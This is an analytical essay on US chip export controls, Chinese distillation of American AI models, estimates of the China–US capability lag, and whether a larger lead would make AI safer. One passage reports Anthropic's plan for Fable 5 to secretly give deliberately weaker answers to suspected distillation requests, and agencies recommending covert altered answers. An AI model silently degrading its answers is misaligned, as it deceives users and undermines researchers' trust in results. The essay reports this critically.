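Anthropic announced on 12 October that new safeguards had cut the reasoning tokens distillers extracted from Claude by 90% to 99%. Reuters' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* adds that, by Anthropic's own measure, the system wrongly flags less than 0.1% of requests, and that the company had banned tens of thousands of accounts.

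A 99% cut in tokens would remove less than 99% of the benefit. Epoch notes that a developer can distil R1's reasoning with about 4 billion tokens. On Lambert's assumption, a hundredth of Alibaba's traffic would still be 15 billion to 38 billion tokens. Only some of those would be reasoning, but a developer that chose its prompts carefully could still learn a good deal. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, and the figure does not cover distillers who train on Claude's final answers or have it grade a student model's work.

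Distillers can also switch to a less protected model. Anthropic observed Z.ai trying to extract Fable's cyber abilities, giving up because the safeguards spoiled the results, and turning to an older Claude model and another American company's best model. So a developer that can choose among several American companies is held back only by the weakest of their defenses.

Some of the access is lawful. Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Google's terms forbid those customers to distil, and in June OpenAI suspended users affiliated with Alibaba on suspicion of distillation. Anthropic bars Chinese-owned companies. It says it has given up significant revenue by blocking suspicious networks, which its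 competitors may not want to do.

Resold conversations are harder to block. The companies that route requests to American models can save their users' questions and the models' replies, then sell the records. Anthropic reports that SenseTime, another Chinese developer, bought such records, and that MiniMax set up its own reselling service through a shell company. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) explains that when a record comes from a legitimate customer doing ordinary work, nothing about the original request looks suspicious.

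What one Chinese developer learns can also reach the others through its open-weight models. They can distil from those models without breaking anyone's terms, and American companies cannot see them do it.

The surest way for a developer to prevent distillation is not to sell access to its model. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos, which is not open to the general public. However, Lambert doubts that any leading developer will soon stop selling access to its models, because selling access is a basic part of the business. He expects restrictions on distillation to be less effective than restrictions on chips and far harder to enforce.

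### Government help and the threat of sanctions

Distillers move between American companies, so each company would benefit from knowing what the others have seen. The companies exchange some information through the Frontier Model Forum, but Just Security cites an April Bloomberg report that they share little because they fear breaking antitrust law. Just Security recommends that regulators confirm that competitors may exchange narrow security information, as regulators did for cyberattacks in 2014.

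In a memo on 23 April, the White House promised to share intelligence with American developers, help them coordinate, and explore ways to hold foreign companies accountable. The memo is a statement of policy, as The Next Web notes, so it binds no one. The day before, a House committee had approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill would give the government 180 days to identify the companies responsible and require it to publish a list of them. Officials would then have to consider adding each company to the Entity List, and the president could choose to freeze its property.

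Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened blacklisting and sanctions over distillation in July. By mid-October the US government had blacklisted no one for it, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. At a July meeting with American officials in Chengdu, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitment. China has since threatened countermeasures if Washington uses the issue to hold back Chinese AI.

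The threat may already have had some effect. One person familiar with the discussions told Reuters that Chinese developers had asked their industry regulator what separates ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection of its output.

### Whether distillation is illegal

It is hard to say what American law would count as stolen in distillation, though officials often call it theft. Sokhansanj considers copyright, patents and trade secrets. Copyright protects work by human authors, so it mostly doesn't cover a model's answers, and distillation doesn't copy the model's software. Distillation also doesn't by itself copy a patented method. A trade secret has to be secret, and anyone with an account can get ordinary answers.

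In July he acknowledged that the trade-secret claim would be different if distillers had obtained full hidden reasoning, but he saw no evidence that they had. In September, Anthropic reported that several distillers had obtained it. If a court accepted Anthropic's evidence, the companies' legal position would be stronger than he thought, at least for reasoning traces.

The way distillers get access is easier to challenge in court. Breaking a website's terms is generally not a crime under the main US hacking law, which the Supreme Court read narrowly in 2021, but returning under a false identity after the owner has cut off access might be. Companies could also sue for breach of contract, though lawyers quoted in the Hindustan Times expect it would be hard to prove who was behind an overseas middleman. Sokhansanj therefore proposes targeting fraudulent access rather than distillation itself.

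That approach would also avoid outlawing something American companies do. Elon Musk testified in 2026 that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and that AI companies generally distil one another's models. Tom's Hardware cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines used several models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data. It also raises the charge that OpenAI and Anthropic trained on pirated books and scraped articles. These facts weaken the moral complaint against Chinese developers, but they do not show whether curbing distillation would slow those developers down.

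### What the defenses cost other users

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, it disclosed in the technical documentation that the model would give deliberately weaker answers to requests that seemed aimed at developing frontier models, without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*. Researchers objected strongly. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* quotes Lambert, who called the plan "appalling", and describes fears that it would obstruct academic work. Researchers comparing models cannot trust their results if one model may be secretly underperforming.

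Anthropic apologised within days. WinBuzzer (2026) reports that Fable would now openly pass suspected distillation requests to an older model. However, distillers can more easily test a safeguard they can see. Three months later, the US security agencies recommended secret measures. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists altered answers and quiet transfers to weaker models among them. The agencies aimed these measures at suspected distillers, but a wrongly suspected customer would have no way of knowing that their answers had been altered or came from a weaker model.

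Sanctions would burden a wider range of companies. American cloud companies would have to screen their customers for links to blacklisted developers, and companies that have built products on Chinese open-weight models might have to replace those models. Nvidia, Microsoft and others warned in a July open letter against "sweeping restrictions" on techniques that matter to AI innovation. Nvidia sells chips to the developers such restrictions would affect.

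### Whether safeguards survive distillation

Anthropic says that Claude's safeguards do not carry over to a model distilled from it. According to ASIS International, the White House memo adds that distillers can deliberately strip out security measures. Both claims are plausible given how distillation works. The distilled model, or student, imitates the examples it is trained on, so if the developer discards refusals as failed answers, the student never learns to refuse. Claude's safeguards also include filters that screen requests and staff who ban accounts, which a student cannot learn from text. But a developer that kept the refusals could train the student to refuse too.

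Anthropic also reports, without giving figures, that its own research found distillation can give a student model dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the exchanges it is trained on contain little about those subjects. If so, blocking dangerous questions would not be enough to keep those abilities from spreading. Sokhansanj considers distillation's effect on safety largely unstudied and wants CAISI to measure whether it adds dangerous abilities and whether it transfers or removes safeguards.

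The US agencies accuse both Z.ai and Moonshot of distillation, yet in government tests Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused most of the plainly malicious cyber requests, while Moonshot's K3 attempted attacks. Z.ai may have trained its model to refuse, or the model may have picked up some refusals from the American models it was distilled from. The tests cannot distinguish between these explanations. Either way, distilling from American models did not by itself determine how safely the resulting models behaved.

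Whether safeguards survive distillation matters less for an open-weight model, since its users can remove them anyway. Distillation makes such a model more dangerous mainly by making it more capable, and would do so even if the model learned to refuse everything the original model refuses.

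## Whether the restrictions have slowed Chinese AI so far

Chinese models trail American ones by about half a year on most estimates, though the evidence on the cause of this lag is much weaker than the evidence on its size. One would expect a lag if premises 3, 4 and 5 were true. But Chinese developers also have less money and mostly follow the lead of American ones, so they might have trailed without any restrictions.

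### Measuring the lag

Analysts can measure how far Chinese models lag American ones by finding when an American model first performed as well as the best current Chinese model, or by forecasting when a Chinese model will match the best current American one. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) did both in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. By the first method, K3's estimated score fell between those of two OpenAI models released 5.3 and 4.4 months earlier. By the second, Chinese models were forecast to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, in March 2027, a lag of 11 months. A government deciding how long to withhold a model needs the forecast, though it is less certain.

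Both calculations need a common scale, because no single test works for long. Weak models score near zero on a hard test, and strong ones get nearly everything right on an easy test. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests by assuming that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (A − D)))

A is the model's ability, D is the ability needed to score 50% on the test, and s is how sharply scores rise around that point. Epoch fits all these numbers together, so it can compare models that took different tests. GPT-5, from August 2025, has an ability of 150 on this scale.

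By this measure, every frontier model since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months up to December 2025, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. In a later comparison, it found that the best open-weight models, a category Chinese developers lead, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026.

The seven-month and four-month averages cover different periods and different groups of models, so the drop between them does not show that China had caught up by three months. A lag in months also shrinks when the frontier speeds up. Converting points into months is itself uncertain. Epoch compares the average open-weight gap in 2026, 8 points, to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, so by that comparison the lag would look twice as long as four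 months.

### Why the measures disagree

The US government's evaluator, CAISI, put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind in spring 2026 and concluded that the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* contrasts this with an independent index on which the gap held steady, and suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda. CAISI belongs to the department that runs the chip controls, but it also tested the model privately and found it weaker than DeepSeek's own report suggested.

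Developers choose tests that flatter their models when they can. Of the 35 results Moonshot published for K3, scaling01 counted 24 that measured vision or work as an agent and none that measured cyberattacks, biology or chemistry. K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35, but on Epoch's difficult mathematics problems it was still behind an OpenAI model seven months older. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* reports that many companies, including American ones, buy training data for the benchmarks on which they are behind. It describes Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as probably narrower than the best American models, although the model's scores are genuine.

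A small gap in benchmark scores can still mean a long lag in time. Bloomberg Intelligence calculated in October 2026 that Chinese models trailed US models by 3% on the LiveBench benchmark, where DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model 83.4. According to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*, the analyst Robert Lea thought this could weaken the case that US restrictions work. But a 2.3-point gap could amount to a lag of a month or a year, depending on how fast the leader's scores are rising.

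The best-known small gap comes from Stanford University's AI Index, which put it at 2.7% in March 2026. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gives the underlying scores, 1,503 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,464 for a ByteDance model. They come from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. On the usual formula for such ratings, a lead of 39 points means that voters prefer the leader

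1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) = 56%

of the time. The 2.7% is just 39 divided by 1,464, which has no clear meaning, because the scale's zero is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 to every score would leave all the predicted votes unchanged and cut the gap to 1.6%. Voters also reward a pleasant style, and they cannot easily tell which of two models would do better at a week of programming.

The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that leading Chinese open-weight models lagged by four to seven months in 2026, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and advocates open models, put the 2026 lag at 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

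| Who measured | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, 2023–2025 | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, from January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | 8 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | Chinese open-weight and closed models, 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Mozilla | Open and closed models, by length of task | 4.4 months |
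| scaling01 | Kimi K3, on Epoch's index | 4.4–5.3 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, on Artificial Analysis's index | 1.2–1.6 months |

All of these estimates measure the lag between public releases, which probably understates the American lead. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it. ChinaTalk adds two months to the lag to account for such delays, since Chinese developers seem to release their models sooner after finishing them.

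President Trump has claimed a lead of a year or more. David Sacks, formerly his AI adviser, put it at only six to nine months, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. No estimate in the table reaches a year, and most are six months or less. Each man's figure suited his case, since Trump was claiming success and Sacks was arguing that the United States cannot afford to slow down because every month matters.

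### The swing between July and November 2026

At its release, K3 scored within three points of Claude Fable 5 on the index published by Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests and ranks models. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) argued that China had shown it could close the gap quickly, even if American developers pulled ahead again. By late November, the best American model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware.

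The gaps of 18 points and three points are not directly comparable, because the index had changed. In September Artificial Analysis made the coding tests harder and gave more weight to tests with private questions or answers. On that version Fable 5 scored 50 and K3 at least 42, so the gap between the same two models may have grown to as much as eight points without either model changing. The firm later reorganised the index again, into nine tests in four equally weighted categories (Raschka, *AA Intelligence Index*).

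American developers had also released stronger models. In July scaling01 suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their best models because they were unsure what the government would allow. If so, Chinese developers appeared to catch up partly because American developers were withholding models, and the gap later widened partly because they stopped doing so.

The lag in months changed much less than the scores did. Tom's Hardware cites an Epoch estimate of six to seven months between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, and suggests the overall lag could reach nine months. Four months is too short to show a trend in either direction.

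### Two explanations of a steady lag

Chinese AI's lag of about half a year is consistent with two explanations. The restrictions may have held China back when it had the researchers, electricity and ambition to catch up. Or Chinese developers might have trailed by about half a year even without the restrictions, which would mean the restrictions made no difference.

Comparing the lag before and after the restrictions could help decide between them, but Epoch's series begins in 2023, after the first rule of October 2022. The restrictions also took effect slowly. Nvidia could sell the H800 to China for the first year, and stockpiles and rented chips weakened the effect of the later rules. The lag since 2023 therefore reflects the effect of leaky, changing restrictions and is a poor guide to what strict ones would do.

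France can buy any chip Nvidia sells, yet Large 4, from the French company Mistral, scores 26 on the current Artificial Analysis index, far below China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A country can evidently fall behind without being subject to export controls. But China has far more AI researchers than France and much larger technology companies, so it might have done better than France with the same access to chips.

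The two stories also make different predictions about things other than the lag.

| | If the restrictions held China back | If they made no difference | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | A gap larger than lower spending explains | A gap that lower spending explains | About fivefold between the countries, with the cause disputed |
| Chip prices | Rise in China as the rules tighten | Follow world prices | H200 servers roughly tripled in price in a year |
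| Service to users | Slows when chips become harder to buy | No worse than in America | Slow after the 2025 H20 ban, but American companies ran short too |
| Size of models and training runs | Lag behind the frontier's growth | Grow with the frontier | Training runs nearly flat until January 2026, then much larger models |
| Time between releases | Lengthens | Stays the same | Steady at Moonshot until late 2026, long at DeepSeek |

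The second story has two versions, and the table cannot distinguish between them. Chinese developers may have had all the chips they wanted, or they may have been short of chips and made up for it with better methods and distillation. High prices and slow service are evidence against the first version but have little bearing on the second.

### Chips, prices and service

The clearest signs of a shortage date from 2025, after Washington stopped sales of the H20 in April. Mint, an Indian newspaper, described slowdowns, usage limits and dropped connections at Chinese AI companies that summer. Moonshot admitted within days of launching Kimi K2 that the model was very slow, and DeepSeek reportedly delayed a model to avoid similar trouble. Alibaba, which has large data centres of its own, coped better. The timing fits the first story well, since the H20 was the main chip for serving users.

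But a developer can protect work on its best model by making users wait, and American companies that face no restrictions have also failed to meet demand. Mint itself concluded that serving users was the bottleneck, while the best-funded Chinese developers were still starting training runs about as large as Western ones.

The prices users pay are a less reliable sign of chip scarcity than server prices. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for K3, up from $4 for K2.6. That could reflect scarce chips, but K3 also has 2.8 times as many parameters as K2.6. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 cost far less per task that month than the top American models, but several cheaper American models cost the same or less. Lea also describes a price war in China, which could keep prices low even when chips are scarce.

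Getting around the restrictions creates difficulties that prices don't reflect. According to 80,000 Hours, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to fly home with the finished model. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, says the chip shortage leaves Chinese researchers less free to try new ideas, which makes it harder to recruit Chinese researchers working in America. She considers chips and memory the limiting factor because abundant electricity cannot replace them.

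### Training runs and release dates

Epoch's estimates of training compute contradict Mint's claim that Chinese training runs matched Western ones in size. DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, took about 3.4 × 10^24 calculations, and Moonshot's K2.5, from January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10^24. Most leading Chinese models released between them fall within that range. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max is an exception, at 1.5 × 10^25, though Epoch marks that figure as speculative. OpenAI had already used about 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4 in 2023, and training compute at the frontier has grown about fivefold a year.

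A binding chip shortage would produce growth this slow over thirteen months, and the slow growth is some of the best evidence that the lack of chips affected the models themselves as well as the service. But a developer can also choose a small training run. OpenAI had plenty of chips and used 4.9 × 10^24 calculations for its open model gpt-oss-120b. Chinese developers that expected to learn from American models' answers also had less reason to pay for a large run.

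The pattern changed in 2026. DeepSeek's V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, and Moonshot's K3 has 2.8 trillion, compared with 1 trillion for Moonshot's earlier models. Parameter counts are an imperfect measure of training compute, but Chinese developers had not hit a fixed limit. Moonshot trains on rented chips, and the rules did not restrict renting until November.

Release dates before that month give little support to the first story. Moonshot released K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, each six months apart. Z.ai released GLM-4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 5 and 5.1 within nine months. DeepSeek took well over a year to get from V3 to V4, and its failed attempt to train on Huawei chips is a plausible reason, but it released several smaller updates in between.

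It is hard to tell from Epoch's scores what caused a period of slow progress in Chinese AI. DeepSeek's V3.2, from December 2025, scored less than a point higher than Alibaba's reasoning model from July, while OpenAI gained nearly four points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. The H20 ban could explain some of this difference. But by April 2026 Moonshot's K2.6 scored five points above V3.2, and no change in the chip rules explains such a quick recovery.

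### What Chinese developers say

At a Beijing conference in January 2026, Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, said a Chinese company had less than a 20% chance of overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years. Tang Jie of Z.ai warned that the gap might be widening. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reports that executives blamed limited computing capacity and the US export controls, and put American computing infrastructure at 10 to 100 times the size of China's. Yao Shunyu of Tencent thought China could catch up in three to five years, and said the main technical obstacle was the lack of advanced chipmaking machines.

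Tang's warning deserves some weight because Z.ai had just sold shares to the public and had reason to sound confident. It is easier for a company to blame export controls, since that excuses its own failures and strengthens its case for state support. These executives know how many chips their researchers request and how many they get, but they know no better than anyone else how their models would have turned out with more chips.

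In AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, a former ByteDance researcher says a lack of chips and good data led some Chinese developers to distil Claude "just to be fast". If that was common, the restrictions encouraged a practice that partly offset their effect. ByteDance's founder, however, banned his developers from distilling other companies' models, reportedly because copying could narrow the gap but would make it hard to get ahead.

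### The delays reported in November 2026

In late November, Reuters reported the first specific delays at leading Chinese developers since the rule on rented chips took effect. The report, which The Business Times published as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, relies on unnamed sources. Neither Z.ai nor Moonshot had confirmed their accounts.

Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November, but Reuters reported that it was delayed. One source attributed the delay partly to American companies' better defenses against distillation. The same source thought the new chip rule could delay the launch further, to the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rule can hardly explain why Z.ai was already behind schedule in November, because it was about a week old when Reuters reported the delay, and data centres already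 serving Chinese customers had until February to get a licence.

Moonshot's delay is still a forecast. A person who knows its operations said the company expected the gap between major releases to grow from the usual six months to at least 12 if it lost all access to overseas computing power. The person estimated that Kimi K4 could slip to about mid-2027. But Moonshot was looking for chips in Europe and planned to approach Chinese chipmakers, so it may be able to replace some of that computing power. It had reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia, a sign that its plans have already been disrupted.

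Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution distinguishes the two causes by which releases they should slow. He told VOA that defenses against distillation mainly affect post-training, when a developer refines an existing model, so they should soon slow the smaller updates between flagship models. He expects limits on rented chips to slow the flagships themselves, because those limits mainly affect pretraining, which gives a new model its basic abilities.

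Z.ai's experience does not fit Chan's distinction neatly. In the week of the Reuters report, it released GLM-5.4, an update built on an existing 750-billion-parameter model, while its new flagship was late. The source blamed distillation defenses for part of the flagship's delay. Chan could still be right about where each measure does most harm, because a flagship needs post-training too. Moonshot fits better, because its source fears for the next flagship because of the chips and says separately that the company now distils Google's and Meta's models because OpenAI's and Anthropic's have become harder to use.

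Differences between companies will be a better test than any one delay. If the chip rule matters more, Moonshot and Alibaba should slow down more than DeepSeek, which relies less on overseas data centres. If distillation defenses matter more, the companies that copied most should slow down most, whichever chips they use.

### Whether the restrictions encouraged open models

The restrictions may also have encouraged open-weight releases, because a developer that publishes its model needs fewer chips of its own to serve users. According to Mint, Hugging Face can buy the Nvidia chips that DeepSeek cannot.

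*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) measures how often programmers copied projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, in the weeks around four US policy events between August 2022 and December 2024. Copies of projects related to language models rose by 0.143 per project per week among programmers the paper links to China, and by 0.012 among those it links to the United States. The paper also finds that Chinese researchers' interest in methods that save computing power grew after the 2022 controls.

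The GitHub result is weak. Jin and colleagues inferred each programmer's country from the time of day, assigning all activity up to hour 17 to China and the rest to the United States. If those hours are in universal time, as GitHub's public records are, the "Chinese" group includes people working during the day in India and most of Europe, and in the morning in New York. One of the four events, the CHIPS and Science Act, was mainly a subsidy for American factories. Another was the December 2024 rule, which came about three weeks before DeepSeek released V3. That release would have prompted a lot of copying even without the rule.

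A surge in programmers copying projects also does not show why Moonshot or Alibaba gave their models away, and Jin and colleagues claim only an association. They note that Chinese policy favored open source before the chip controls, including in the five-year plan that began in 2021. Companies that are behind also have commercial reasons to publish their models, as Mistral's releases show.

Alibaba is an exception. As the restrictions tightened, it sold access to its larger Qwen 4 model without publishing the weights. Alibaba has its own data centres, so this fits the idea that companies publish weights partly because they lack the chips to serve users. The restrictions have probably strengthened an existing preference for open models, at least among the startups, but the evidence is circumstantial.

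### How much of the lag the restrictions explain

The Institute for Progress, which favors the restrictions, has made the most direct estimate of how far the computing gap sets Chinese models back. According to ChinaTalk, it calculated that the top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the top Chinese ones, including what the Chinese developers rent. It estimated that this gap alone should put Chinese models about 13 months behind, and that distillation recovers about half of that. The remaining six and a half months is close to the observed lag, but the institute had little evidence for its estimate of distillation's effect, so the match is weaker support than it appears.

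The institute's figures imply that effective compute at the frontier grows about thirteenfold a year. At that rate, the delay from the restrictions depends on how much of the computing gap they caused. If they caused only the factor of 1.6 that the AI Futures Project attributes to higher costs, they have set Chinese models back about two months, and those models would otherwise be four or five months behind. If the restrictions also caused Chinese companies to spend only a quarter as much, the factor is 6.4 and the delay is nearly nine months, so Chinese models would be roughly level without the restrictions.

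The true figure is probably between these two. The lower one leaves out companies that want more chips than they can buy, and the higher one assumes that Chinese companies would have spent as much as far richer American ones. Both would be too high if the shortage drove developers to distil.

It is well established that Chinese developers are short of chips, partly because of the restrictions. The shortage has probably put their best models a few months behind where they would otherwise have been, though this is less certain. No evidence supports the claim that the restrictions made no difference, and very little supports the claim that they produced a one-year lead. It is unknown whether China would have caught up without them.

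## Whether a larger lead would make AI safer

Premise 6 concerns how Americans would use the months the restrictions gain them. Supporters expect a lead of 12 to 24 months to relieve the pressure to rush. They then expect developers and governments to spend the time on testing and rules, and democracies to use the resulting power well. Chip controls can help produce the lead, but they don't oblige anyone to use it in these ways.

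### What a lead could be used for

A lead can help defenders even if nobody slows down. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, well before any Chinese developer had a comparable model. Anthropic reports that Mozilla used it to fix more Firefox security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Once users install a fix, a criminal with an equivalent Chinese model can no longer exploit that flaw. A longer lead would give slower organisations, such as hospitals, more time to catch up.

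A lead could also let American developers slow down without being overtaken. In his September essay, Amodei writes that he saw little point in slowing down in 2023 because models were too weak to act on their own or seriously deceive anyone, so researchers would have had little to study. Current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can examine. If he is right, a month's delay is more useful when models are close to being dangerous than it was years earlier. But a country that saves its lead for that point has to keep racing until then.

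The current lead is too short to provide the extra year or two he has in mind. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of his second essay, reports that in November he estimated that American models were rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

The US lead may already be large enough to allow a smaller slowdown. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate on its own and probably stay ahead, partly because each gain in ability requires multiplying the computing power used. If American developers permanently gave up half their training compute while effective compute at the frontier kept growing fifteenfold a year, they would face a one-time delay of ln 2 / ln 15 = 0.26 years, or about three months. A lead of six or seven months could cover that delay without tighter chip controls, but it could not cover a year's pause.

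### What obliges anyone to slow down

Most of the precautions that would use up the lead are voluntary. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside each company with the same access as employees, as supervisors sometimes do in banks. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Anthropic has begun to allow this and OpenAI has promised to. Anthropic also keeps a newly trained frontier model out of research on its successors for 14 days, except for safety work. It has paused general releases of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse, but it could reverse any of these decisions at any time.

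| What supporters expect | Position in the United States, December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators inside companies | Voluntary |
| A wait before a new model helps to build the next | Anthropic's own 14-day rule; Amodei wants 60 to 90 days by law |
| Testing by outsiders before release | Voluntary |
| Power to block a dangerous model | No general law; occasional export orders against particular models |
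| A slower pace across the industry | No law |

President Trump sees the American lead as a reason to keep going. ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), a reprint from Al Jazeera, reports that in September he refused to be "putting on brakes" on the grounds that people who want brakes want to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot". Two weeks earlier he had suggested that winning would itself help to address the risks, according to Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). That suggestion matches premise 6 but leaves out the slowdown.

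According to 80,000 Hours, his former adviser David Sacks also argues for speed, but because the lead is short. If officials treat both a short lead and a long one as reasons for speed, lengthening the lead will not slow anyone down. A longer lead might matter more to a politician like House Speaker Mike Johnson, who told reporters he wanted "some guardrails" but did not want America to lose its edge.

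Trump has mostly left safety to the companies. MyJoyOnline's *Trump rules out joint US-China venture to develop AI* reports that he called the document the companies signed at the White House in September "morally binding" and said he believed in "tremendous self-regulation". According to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Congress is divided and inactive, and major safety legislation is unlikely before a serious incident.

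Supporters of chip restrictions can reply that politics may change. In a September poll, 44% of Trump's supporters said they would prefer a pause in AI development if one were possible. Fortune (2026) reported that in July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. A later president or Congress could do more with an 18-month lead than with a three-month one. This seems to me the most persuasive defense of premise 6, but the lead would help only if someone used it. Until then, American developers could use the same chips to reach dangerous abilities sooner.

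### Rivals at home

Export controls on China do not affect competition among American companies. The leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, shortly before Amodei announced Anthropic's training delay. Even in Anthropic's favorable scenario for 2028, several companies compete at the frontier, all of them American. One of them could be two years ahead of China but only three months ahead of its nearest American competitor.

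In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's caution depends on its lead over the nearest rival and on enmity, which is how much the teams mind each other's success. If enmity is 0.5 and an American rival is 0.1 behind in capability, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, whether China is 0.3 or 0.6 behind. American companies may mind each other's success less than they would mind China's. If that lowered enmity to 0.2, the leader's safety level would rise to 0.5, but pushing China further back would still not raise it.

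American AI companies are all subject to the same government, unlike their foreign competitors. Supporters can therefore hope that the existing chip controls will hold back China while American law restrains American companies, though the United States currently has no such law.

Leading may also speed up everyone else. Amodei acknowledges that this applies to his own company, Anthropic. He says the leading developer has more power to move others toward good practices, but being ahead "also accelerates the field". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the added influence doesn't justify the acceleration, since he considers even Anthropic's precautions inadequate and believes a company could set the example from second place. Countries face a similar problem, because each American advance gives Chinese developers something to copy.

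### Who would control the lead

Martha Jones, of the small research group Failure-First, objects to Anthropic's 2028 paper on the grounds that owning most of the world's AI chips does not make a country's use of them democratic. She accepts that Chinese AI poses real military and surveillance risks, but argues that concentrating the strongest models in a few American companies leaves those companies largely to evaluate themselves. She also points out that Australia helps write international AI standards without any advantage in computing power. Her group tests AI systems, so it has an interest in the independent evaluation she recommends.

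Amodei agrees with part of this. In June he wrote that neither governments nor companies could safely be trusted with full control of very powerful AI. He proposed that courts or a legal panel be able to switch off autonomous weapons, and that Congress ban their use inside the country and stop agencies from buying Americans' personal data for mass analysis. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains that Amodei's November essay still does not address how to restrain the officials who could shut a model down. Amodei had proposed protection against political favoritism in June, but chip controls could be in force for years before Congress passed any of these measures.

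Americans can contest abuses through courts, elections and newspapers in ways that Chinese citizens cannot. That is a reason to prefer an American lead to a Chinese one, but it is part of a separate argument about power, and it doesn't show that an American model built in a hurry would be safe. Even on power, the essay *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* objects that authoritarian rule at home does not prove that a state threatens others.

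### Mutually assured deregulation

A more serious worry is that talk of a race with China leads governments to remove safety rules. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", in which a government removes rules to move faster, hoping to secure a lead and then write better rules from a position of strength. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, thinks this leaves every country less safe.

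His American examples include Senator Ted Cruz, who wanted to beat China through innovation instead of "European-style regulations", and a ten-year ban on state AI laws that the House passed in May 2025 but that never became law. His Chinese example is milder. In 2023 regulators dropped a draft requirement to license all generative AI services in advance but kept their political censorship rules. Each government can cite the other's leniency to justify its own.

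Abiri argues that the bargain makes sense only if the lead lasts, rules slow developers down a lot, and speed makes a country more secure. He rejects all three claims. Against the first, he cites figures from Stanford's AI Index showing that the gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Those percentages are hard to interpret, and estimates of the lead in months have stayed at around half a year. As he says, any one American ability does seem to reach China within months, but American developers have kept producing new ones, so the overall lead has lasted.

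He cites Dechezleprêtre and Sato's review of pollution rules, which supports his claim that regulation costs little, but not his view that good regulation often helps developers move faster.

Abiri's main target is deregulation, which Amodei opposes too. Someone who wants chip controls so that America can adopt stricter rules without losing its lead could accept most of Abiri's case. But warnings about China can be used to argue for either stricter rules or deregulation. Abiri quotes Amodei telling Congress in 2023 that an American pause would hand power to adversaries. He also quotes Anthropic's 2025 request that the government remove "regulatory and procedural barriers to rapid AI deployment". Officials can act on the warning and ignore the appeal for safety rules. So far Washington has imposed binding limits on China's access to chips while relying on voluntary safety commitments.

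### How Beijing might respond

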